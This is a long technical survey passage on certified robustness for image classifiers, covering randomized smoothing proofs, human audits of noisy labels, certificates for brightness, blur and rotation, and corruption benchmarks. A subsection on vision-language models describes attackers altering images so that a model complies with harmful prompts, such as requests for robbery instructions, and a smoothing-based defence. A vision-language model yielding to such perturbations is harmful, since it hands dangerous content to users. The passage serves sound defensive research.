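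Later work found the same problem at a limit that researchers commonly treat as imperceptible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, and the rest were ambiguous.

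By this count, about 7% of the test images no longer fit their original labels after the attacks. Removing those images raised the classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small, and its labellers were not independent of the team. It also tested changes optimized to fool an unusually robust model, so it is weak evidence about random noise at 8/255. But it does show that changes within a conventional limit can alter the right answer.

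Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing the spoiled images from the benchmark and designing attacks that keep images valid. This preserves much of the case for norm-bounded tests, but interpreting those tests then depends on human labels.

### A human audit

When noise is random, people can estimate how often it changes the right answer by checking a sample. A random sample is not enough to check a worst-case certificate, because it would probably miss the few changes that matter. The audit described here suits noise that comes from the world or from an attacker's imprecision. When a system adds its own noise, people don't need to be able to read the noisy copies, but every change within the certified radius must leave the right answer unchanged. That radius is the distance over which the smoothed system's answer provably stays the same.

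Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) provide the closest published model for such an audit in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They asked about 2,000 people whether photographs contained a car, before and after eight kinds of change, including Gaussian noise. For each kind, they used 1,000 pairs of images, and five people labelled each image. They then looked for the level of visible change at which human accuracy dropped significantly, and required machines to perform as well on images changed up to that level as on the originals.

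An audit for a guarantee should differ from Hu and colleagues' study in two ways. They showed each image for a fifth of a second to make the comparison with machines fair, but people establishing the right answer should take as long as they need. A guarantee also needs an upper bound on the rate of changed answers, because failing to detect a drop in accuracy isn't evidence that there is none, especially in a small sample.

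The labellers should name the answer without seeing the original, and they need an option for "cannot tell". Asking only whether an input looks normal is not enough. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied images that testing tools had altered until a classifier's answer no longer matched the original label. For one tool, people accepted 90% of the altered house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Two automatic filters had accepted every image from that tool, because they check for resemblance to the training data and not for the right answer. (The tools search for failures, so these rates don't apply to random noise.)

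Riccio and Tonella used two labellers per image and discarded the images on which they disagreed about validity. For house numbers, this removed 24% to 32% of each tool's output. An audit should keep such images, since they may well be those where the noise has made the answer unclear.

In a hypothetical audit for handwritten digits, an engineer draws 1,000 base images at random for each of four noise strengths and adds noise once to each. Five people label every noisy image and some clean ones as a check on the labellers. An image keeps its answer if at least four labellers name the original digit. It has a new answer if at least four agree on another digit, and otherwise it counts as "cannot tell".

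| Noise strength σ | New answer | Cannot tell | Total out of 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.63% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1.57% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 2.42% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 46 | 58 | 7.17% |

The last column is the exact binomial bound, applied to changed answers instead of system failures. If the tolerated rate is 2%, the engineer should choose σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3 the observed rate is only 1.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 2%. The engineer fixed the strengths in advance and tests them in increasing order, stopping at the first one that fails, so the chance of accepting any strength whose true rate exceeds 2% is at most 5%. The labelling takes 20,000 judgements, or about 28 hours at five seconds each.

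The tolerated rate should depend on what the guarantee promises. Let p be the probability that the system's answer on a noisy input differs from the original label, and q the probability that the right answer does. The system can be wrong on a noisy input only if at least one of these happens, so

true failure probability ≤ p + q.

Suppose the engineer wants to promise at most 3% and has bounded p at 1%. This leaves 2% for q. Setting σ = 0.2 gives a total of 2.57%, which is within the promise. If each bound has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. A promise of 0.1% would need a much stricter audit, because even with no changed answers in 3,000 noisy images, the bound on q alone would take up the full 0.1%.

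These figures are averages over base images and don't bound the rate for the worst one. The nine problem images at σ = 0.2 might come from a few faint digits that become unreadable almost every time. The engineer should draw more noisy versions of those nine and of other doubtful images. If the answer doesn't change in sixty draws of one image, the upper bound on that image's rate is 4.9%. If faint digits are the cause, the engineer can exclude them from the stated set with a rule about contrast, then repeat the audit on fresh images.

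The noise affects images unequally for other reasons too. Hu and colleagues note that brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, while brightening a bright photograph hides it. Their limits also differed between datasets. On a scale from 0 for no visible change to 1 for complete loss, people tolerated artificial frost up to 0.84 on one collection of photographs and 0.61 on another of much lower resolution.

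A stronger perturbation doesn't always change the right answer more often. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used image generators to produce inputs that classifiers got wrong. When they made the initial perturbation step ten times larger for one type of generator, the share of valid house-number images that kept their digit fell from 15 of 26 to 4 of 22. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the share that kept their label rose from 29 of 47 to 37 of 54. The samples are small and include only images that the classifiers got wrong, but the results are a reason to test each strength instead of extrapolating from one.

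Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 14 kinds of image corruption on 7,718 people. At the same level of visible damage, people coped about equally well with different types of noise, but neural networks did not. So an engineer could save work by auditing one type of noise thoroughly and checking the others with smaller samples, but would still have to test the system on each type.

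A model could also do some of the labelling. The risk of an attacker fooling it matters less here because the noise is random, and people can measure the model's error rate on a subset. The bound on q has to account for that error rate.

### When the answer should change

Lowering σ is an option only if the engineer is free to choose its value. If repeated photographs show that the camera's noise has σ = 0.4, a guarantee at σ = 0.2 applies only to a camera with less noise. When the real noise fails the audit, the engineer has to change the specification instead of lowering σ.

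First, the engineer has to decide whether the right answer describes the noisy input or what the input represents. A speed limit is a fact about the road, so if camera noise makes a 50 sign look like a 60, the limit is still 50. A car that reads 60 has made an error, even if every person would also read 60. When an algorithm has to analyse a noisy graph, the right answer describes that graph, so the noise can change it. Some inputs allow either choice. If a typist's slip turns a dose of 15 mg into 50 mg, the right answer changes if the question is what dose is written in the note, but not if the question is what dose the doctor prescribed.

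If the question is about the input itself, F should compare the output with the right answer for the noisy input. The tester then doesn't need to correct for changed answers, but does need a new label for every draw. For text, labeling can mean judging whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. If the answer is a number, the specification can allow it to change. Spielman and Teng suggest preserving such quantities only approximately, and give the example of a graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its points.

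If the question is about the world, the original label remains right, but the noise may have destroyed the evidence for it, as it did in the 46 unreadable images at σ = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues give the human labeller a separate class for inputs that cannot be labelled, but the classifiers they study have to choose a digit. A deployed system can have a "cannot tell" output that triggers a second photograph or a human decision, and the specification can accept that output on unreadable inputs.

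The specification also has to limit refusals, or a system that always refuses would pass. In the example, people could not identify the digit in 4.6% of the images at σ = 0.4, so a system that refuses 30% of all images at that noise level refuses many readable digits. The specification could count each refusal on a readable input as a failure, perhaps with a lower weight than a wrong answer.

Refusing to answer whenever a stability check fails does not replace checking that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that return an answer only if they can certify it as stable for the input they receive. This catches inputs close to a point where the model's answer changes, but it would not catch an altered digit that people read as a 5 if the model stably classifies it as a 3.

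## Gaussian noise on images

Gaussian noise changes each colour value of an image by an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof behind randomized smoothing is simplest for this noise. It shows how a vote over noisy copies of one image gives a certificate that also covers nearby images.

### From votes to a certified radius

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first tight one, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the same information. They start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and an image x whose colour values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often on noisy copies:

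g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + ε) = c], where ε is Gaussian noise of strength σ.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Use the exact binomial method to find a lower bound p on the probability of A, at 99.9% confidence.
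4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The second step needs fresh copies because the winner of a small vote tends to get a larger share of that vote than its true share. The radius R is a Euclidean length, and the length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. No change shorter than R can alter g's answer.

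### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Suppose an attacker changes x by δ, so the noisy copies now centre on x + δ. All we know about f is that it returned A on at least a share p of the copies around x. To find how far this share could fall, we consider the worst f consistent with that bound. The region where f gives another answer has probability at most 1 − p under the original noise, and the worst f is the one for which this region gains the most probability when the noise shifts.

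At the point x + z, the shift multiplies the probability density by

exp(δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This factor depends on z only through δ·z, which measures how far the point lies in the direction of the shift. The adversary therefore does best by giving wrong answers on everything beyond a flat plane perpendicular to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a plane that cuts off a probability of 1 − p lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The change brings the centre closer to the plane by ‖δ‖. The probability that f still returns A is then

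Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). For any longer change, the flat classifier fits the same count and g's answer flips.

The last formula also gives a smoothed guarantee over a continuous set of base inputs. If f is right on 99% of noisy copies of one image at σ = 0.5, it returns the same answer on at least 90.8% of the noisy copies of every image within a distance of 0.5.

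### A radius of 1.16 and noise of length 194

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of values, 0.5 × 388, or about 194.

The noise is so long because the squares of 150,528 independent changes add up. But this length is spread over all directions, and in any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The attacker's change shifts every noisy copy in the same direction, so its effect on the vote depends on how its length compares with 0.5. A change of length 1.16 is 2.33 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues explain that the large random noise drowns out the small adversarial change.

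The guarantee covers any change shorter than 1.16, including one chosen by an attacker, but not changes of length 194. Up to 1% of random changes of that length make f give a different answer, and an attacker could search for changes that also alter g's answer.

A perturbation of length 1.16 is enough to change one colour value from black to white. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A change of 8/255 per value, the limit Bartoldson and colleagues used, fits within the radius only if it affects fewer than about 1,400 values, under 1% of the image.

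Sampling reduces the radius further. If f returns the top answer on exactly 99% of the noisy copies, the certified radius depends on the number of copies as follows:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound p at 99.9% confidence | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.1% | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 98.9% | 1.145 |

The radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 here, even if all 100,000 copies agree. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

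### The smoothed model and the original

The proof covers the smoothed classifier g but not the original model f. Even when g is certified at x, f can fail on a point extremely close to x, because a few wrong points barely affect the vote. The CIFAR-10 network from the first section rarely erred in random noise, yet attacks defeated it on every image. Voting could give such a network certified answers, but anyone who then deploys the original network without voting has no guarantee. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also attaches the certificate to the smoothed classifier.

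An operator who wants the protection therefore has to run the vote on every query, and unlike the original model, the vote can abstain. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force many abstentions, so a system that has to answer every query needs a larger safety margin.

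The base classifier f also has to classify noisy images accurately. A photograph with noise at σ = 0.5 looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. Later researchers often put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can include the denoiser.

Gaussian noise can also test the original model directly. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) adds it to a test set and estimates a level that the model's average error will stay below with 95% probability. The estimate applies to the model people actually use, but it covers only random noise and the average over that test set, and it gives no certified radius.

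### How the noise's shape determines what it covers

With Gaussian noise, g's answer provably stays the same for every change up to a certain Euclidean length. Other noise distributions suit other limits on the attacker, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) works out which distribution suits which limit.

Their argument is easiest to see when the noise is uniform inside a solid. A small shift of the solid uncovers a sliver of new points, and in the worst case f is wrong on all of them. Among solids of equal volume, the best one has the smallest sliver under the most damaging shift the attacker may make. The best solid is a ball if the limit is on the shift's Euclidean length, and a cube if it is on the sum of the absolute changes. Uniform noise in a cube is the same as independent uniform noise on each value. Yang and colleagues call these solids Wulff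 crystals, after a physicist who studied crystal shapes in 1901.

The experiments support this. When the absolute changes to an image could total at most 2, uniform noise gave certificates for 42% of ImageNet photographs and Laplace noise for 26%. When changes were measured by Euclidean length, other noise distributions with round contours did about as well as the Gaussian but no better.

The proof of optimality applies only to images where the vote is close. For a limit on the sum of changes, the radius is 2√3σ(p − 1/2) under uniform noise and still σΦ⁻¹(p) under Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, uniform noise gives the larger radius, 0.35 compared with 0.26. At p = 0.99, Gaussian noise does, with 1.16 compared with 0.85. Uniform noise did better in the experiments partly because many images have close votes and partly because Yang and colleagues used the best strength of each noise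 at each radius.

### Why limits on each pixel are hard to certify

Attack researchers most often limit the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm), as in the 8/255 tests. Cohen and colleagues suspected that some other noise would certify robustness under this limit as naturally as Gaussian noise does under a limit on Euclidean length. Three papers in February 2020 proved that no noise does so for large images.

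*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values. On the image above, independent noise changes this sum with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 388, or 194. If the top answer has a probability of 0.99, the vote flips once the sum moves by 2.33 × 194, about 451. An attacker can move the sum that far by adding 0.003 to each of the 150,528 values, because these changes all push the same way, while the random changes mostly cancel.

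The certified change per value is therefore R divided by the square root of the number of values. With the same σ and p, the limit is 5.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, and 0.76/255 for the larger image. Certifying 8/255 for the larger image with the same vote would require a σ of about 5.2, more than five times the whole range from black to white.

Kumar and colleagues' argument applies to noise that is independent and identically distributed across values. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to every noise distribution that has to work for all base classifiers. For at least 99% of the values, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of values, so dividing the Gaussian radius by the square root of that number is already close to optimal. Yang and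 colleagues prove a similar limit even for noise that varies from image to image.

Their result covers only proofs that rely solely on the probabilities of f's answers. A method that gathers more information about f can therefore do better, but the one they discuss is 100 times slower.

Higher resolution does not by itself tighten the limit per value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sharper image of the same scene tolerates more noise. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a 224 by 224 image at σ = 2 contains at least as much usable detail as a 56 by 56 image at σ = 0.5. The larger σ exactly offsets the larger square root of the number of values, and both images have the same limit of about 3/255 per value. The limit does tighten with resolution when σ has to stay fixed, for example because the model stops working in stronger noise.

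### The method in 2026

The 2020 limits still apply, and in November 2026 *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* again described the method as giving a guarantee over a Euclidean ball. Researchers have made progress on choosing σ and on reducing the computation required.

A stronger noise extends the reach of the certificate but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show this trade-off:

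| Noise strength σ | Correct on unaltered images | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Some images tolerate much more noise than others, so a single σ suits few of them. But if σ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker's change might alter the choice. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate holds as long as σ stays constant within the certified ball. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. The method adds about 60% to the computation for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, it certified 15.6% more images at radius 0.5 and 20% more at 0.75 than earlier methods that adapt the noise.

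*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. This cut certification time by nearly a factor of ten.

The main alternative to smoothing uses no noise. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L. The certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L, and computing it takes a single run of the network. With L = 1, a gap of 1.64 gives the same radius of 1.16 as the example above. The certificate holds with certainty and covers the network that gives the answer, but that network has to be designed and trained for it, whereas smoothing works with any existing model.

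*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales this approach to a billion parameters, objects that smoothing can issue false certificates and is therefore unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. The objection is decisive in those settings but matters less elsewhere, because reducing the risk takes relatively little extra computation. If the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, lowering the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same bound. The paper's other objection, that certification takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, is harder to answer.

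Published progress in smoothing should also be interpreted carefully, because many papers report the average certified radius over a test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. A program that always answers "dog", for example, has an unlimited radius on every photograph of a dog. They also found that training methods which raised the average made models less robust on hard images. This weakens a smoothed guarantee, which depends on the worst base input.

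### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The flat-boundary formula also gives an estimate for the original model. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, note that if the boundary is flat and f errs on a share μ of noisy copies, the nearest error lies at a distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original, so a model can have a low error rate on noisy images even when there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original. Doubling the distance to 0.46 would require cutting the error rate in the same noise from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

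Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image, they found the noise strength that caused a 1% error rate and then ran an attack to find a nearby error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. Networks trained against attacks deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

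The formula is only an estimate, because a thin region of errors can lie close to an image while adding almost nothing to the error rate. In one example, an ImageNet model classified a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula estimated the distance to the nearest such error as 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024. This agrees with Goodfellow's argument that the volume of errors does not determine how easily an attacker finds one.

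At a 1% error rate and σ = 0.5, Ford's formula and the certificate both give a distance of 1.16. This is a proved minimum distance to a change of answer for the smoothed model, but only an estimate for the original model, where an attack may succeed at a smaller distance. A related theorem shows that, for every model, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but it does not cover the clean image.

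This makes noise an easy first test of a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that stronger attacks had since broken, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Two noisy copies of an image rarely produce exactly the same sentence, so a vote over sentences would almost never have a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that sorts each answer into a class such as "harmful" or "harmless", or groups answers that mean the same. The vote is then over these classes or groups. The prompt stays fixed while noise is added to the image.

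They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on prompts that asked for harmful content, such as instructions for a bank robbery. An attacker can alter the accompanying image to make the model comply. They used Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 and had the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 judge whether the answers were harmful. The average certified radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. At least one prompt got no certificate because the model's answers to it were mostly harmful even without an attack.

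With 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000, the average radius was about half as large, and the share of prompts certified fell by about 15%. Copies of an image can run in parallel, so up to about 50 took 1.6 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards, and 100 took 2.8 seconds. A run with 1,000 took 38 seconds. Using fewer copies therefore makes certification fast enough for some uses, but reduces the radius.

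The certificate applies to the majority verdict. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the individual answers could be harmful even though "harmless" wins the vote. A system that certifies the verdict and then shows the user an unchecked answer from a new noisy copy can therefore still do harm. Seferis and colleagues write at one point that the radius is a sound bound for the original model, but their proof covers only the smoothed system.

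Seferis and colleagues show that the judge's own errors do not invalidate the bound if it errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones as often as it mistakes harmless ones for harmful. If a judge misses 40% of harmful answers, never misjudges a harmless one, and labels 95% of answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is 91.7%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.82 to 0.69. The verdict is still stable within 0.82, regardless of the judge's errors.

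None of this restricts an attacker who edits the prompt. Seferis and colleagues leave text to future work because it has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification is still best suited to the parts of multimodal models that process images, and certifying the whole path from input to written answer remains difficult.

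### When Gaussian noise is a good choice

Gaussian noise is easiest to justify when the operator adds it, because the proof works for any model and the radius follows from one probability. The attacker's changes may still not fit in a Euclidean ball. A faint pattern over a small part of the image may fit, but a printed sticker usually won't. Changing each color value in a 50-by-50-pixel square by 0.5 produces a perturbation of length 43, far beyond a radius of 1.16.

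Gaussian noise has some physical basis as a model of real disturbances, because many small independent errors in a camera's electronics add up to something close to a bell curve. But the noise that comes from light itself grows with brightness, and later processing mixes neighbouring pixels, so their errors in the finished image are no longer independent.

Ford and colleagues found that such details can matter a great deal. An ImageNet model trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly when strong Gaussian noise was added just before classification, but only 10% when the noisy images were saved as JPEGs first, although people could hardly see the difference. An engineer who measures noise at the sensor should therefore add it there and then run the camera's real processing. Certificates for injected noise don't have this problem, because any processing after the injection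 counts as part of f.

The more basic weakness is that independent noise never changes the scene. At σ = 0.5, it shifts the average brightness of the 224 by 224 image with a standard deviation of only 0.0013. A passing cloud that darkens every value by 0.1 shifts that average by about 78 standard deviations, so no practical number of draws would include anything like it. The darkening also has a length of 39, far outside the certified radius. Training on Gaussian noise doesn't reliably help with such changes either. In Ford and colleagues' tests, it lowered an ImageNet model's accuracy in artificial fog from 60% to 54%.

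## Corruptions and natural shifts in images

A passing cloud changes all 150,528 values in a photograph, but one number, the amount of darkening, describes most of the change. Independent pixel noise doesn't capture such changes, so perturbation models for cameras tend to describe changes to the whole scene. Some vary a few parameters, such as brightness or angle, which makes proofs possible. Others simulate weather or use a generative model to redraw the picture. The resulting images look more realistic, but a system that works in simulated fog may still fail in real fog.

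### Smoothing over brightness and blur

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, moved the noise from the pixels to the parameters of a transformation. Write T(x, β) for the image x after a transformation of strength β, such as adding β to every colour value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer over random strengths:

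g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(T(x, β)) = c], where β is Gaussian noise of strength σ.

The proof requires that two transformations in a row add up to one:

T(T(x, γ), β) = T(x, γ + β).

If an attacker brightens the image by γ, this only moves the centre of the noise by γ, just as changing the pixels moves the centre of pixel noise. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), in units of brightness.

With σ = 0.4, the radius reaches 0.4 once f gives the same answer on 84.1% of the randomly brightened and darkened copies. On a 224 by 224 image, a brightness change of 0.4 has a Euclidean length of 155, over 130 times the radius of 1.16 in the pixel-noise example. The certificate covers such a large change because the attacker can move in only one direction and all of the noise lies along it.

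*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified ImageNet classifiers against several such transformations. For brightness changes of up to 40% of the range, the smoothed model's answers were correct and certified on 70.0% of the test photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 72.2%, so the certificate covered nearly all its correct answers. An ordinary network scored 74.4% on unaltered photographs, but attacks within the same brightness range cut its accuracy to 18.4%.

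Blur needs a different noise distribution, because one can add blur to an image but not a negative amount of it. Two Gaussian blurs in a row add up if α, the strength of each, is the square of its width. Li and colleagues therefore drew α from an exponential distribution, which is never negative. If its mean is m, an attacker's blur of strength α can multiply the share of wrong answers by at most e^(α/m). The vote is safe as long as that share stays below a half, which gives a radius of

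m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, the radius is 39, which corresponds to a blur about six pixels wide. On ImageNet, 51.6% of the photographs were classified correctly with a certificate covering blurs up to six pixels wide. Attacks within the same range reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 8.2%.

These proofs fail if the transformations don't add up exactly. Li and colleagues let brightened values go above white, but a real camera clips them at 1. If a value of 0.9 rises by 0.3, the camera records 1, and lowering it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.9. A certificate for unclipped brightness therefore doesn't strictly cover an overexposed photograph.

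### Why rotations are harder

After a rotation, the pixels no longer line up with the grid, so software fills in each new pixel by averaging nearby pixels from the original. Rotating a photograph by 15° twice gives a slightly different image from rotating it by 30° once, and rotating it back doesn't restore the original.

A system may receive an image that someone has already rotated. With pixel noise, a large enough certified radius around the altered image also covers the original. A certified range of rotations doesn't, because no further rotation exactly restores the original. Fischer and colleagues bound the averaging error and add pixel noise inside the vote to absorb it. On ImageNet, finding the largest error over all angles took too much computation, so they checked ten random angles per image. Those certificates hold against random rotations but not against an attacker who searches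 for the worst angle.

Li and colleagues solved this by covering the whole range of angles. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and certify each rotated image against small pixel changes. They then prove that rotating to any angle in between produces an image within the certified radius of one of these. This gave correct answers, certified against any rotation of up to 30°, on 30.4% of ImageNet photographs.

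The smoothed model classified only 46.2% of unrotated photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network, and under the strongest rotation attacks the two scored almost the same (37.8% and 37.0%). Someone who needs a proof against deliberate rotation may accept the lower accuracy, but the ordinary network would probably make fewer mistakes on images from a camera that has slipped on its mount. Another option is to use voting without a certificate. When Fischer and colleagues took a vote among an ordinary ImageNet network's predictions for 1,000 rotated copies of each image, accuracy under the worst of 100 random rotations rose from 56% to 76%.

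*GSmooth* (2022) points out that both methods handle only transformations with convenient mathematical properties. Falling snow has no such properties, so the certificates don't cover it. Training for certified changes helped only a little with other kinds. On strong simulated corruptions of ImageNet photographs, the model that Li and colleagues trained for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts scored 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method without certificates.

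### Simulated weather

For conditions without a usable formula, one can simulate the condition and count failures. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) writes the usual score as

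E[P(f(c(x)) = y)],

where the expectation runs over corruptions c and the probability over labelled images (x, y). In practice, researchers average the accuracy over all corruptions with equal weight, although, as the paper notes, nobody can be certain how often each occurs in the real world. Equal weights are themselves a perturbation model, one in which frost is as common as JPEG compression.

The weight given to each severity level also matters. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to redraw ImageNet objects in 14 conditions, including snow, fog and several artistic styles. For each class and condition, they trained a small set of extra parameters whose effect they could increase gradually, for example from light snowfall to an object buried in snow. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking can change with severity. In the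 painting style, for instance, a standard vision transformer did better than the other models at a mild level and worse at a strong one.

Suppose model A fails on 2% of images in light snow and 40% in heavy snow, while model B fails on 8% and 20%. If both levels count equally, B has the lower average failure rate, at 14% compared with 21% for A. But if 95% of snowy days have light snow, A is better, at 3.9% compared with 8.6%. A single average over severities is therefore not enough to choose between the models without local weather records.

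Generated images also need to be checked for changes in the correct answer. In the cartoon style, most classifiers failed abruptly at one level, perhaps because they switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class, which is defensible. The generator also sometimes lost the object. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that caught 88% of those images and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of these were hard images, so discarding them made the classifier look more robust than it was.

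Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated weather with real weather. A classifier trained on real photographs stayed at about 95% accuracy in mild generated snow, rain and fog, and became less accurate at stronger levels. Even then, it was more accurate than on real photographs of the same conditions. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as lower image quality and noise. Leaving these out makes it easier to study the effect of snow alone, but it is a drawback when estimating failures in deployment, because photographs taken in a snowstorm combine all of these effects.

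### What natural test sets showed in 2020

A natural distribution shift is a difference between test and deployment inputs that arises without anyone editing individual inputs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural shifts. The test sets with natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had helped create by repeating the original collection process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

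More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so the study had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard photographs and 75% on new ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it lost 14 points and A lost five. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard photographs, acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones, and β gives the expected accuracy on the new photographs of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard set typically score 70% on the new one, A has an effective robustness of +5 points. If those that score 90% on the standard set typically score 78% on the new one, B has an effective robustness of −2 points.

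By this measure, robustness to simulated corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on the two main collections of new photographs. The correlation across models was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. It was higher, at 0.61 and 0.52, for two sets of still frames from videos, and Taori and colleagues could not explain why. Training on larger and more varied data was the only technique that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case, it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

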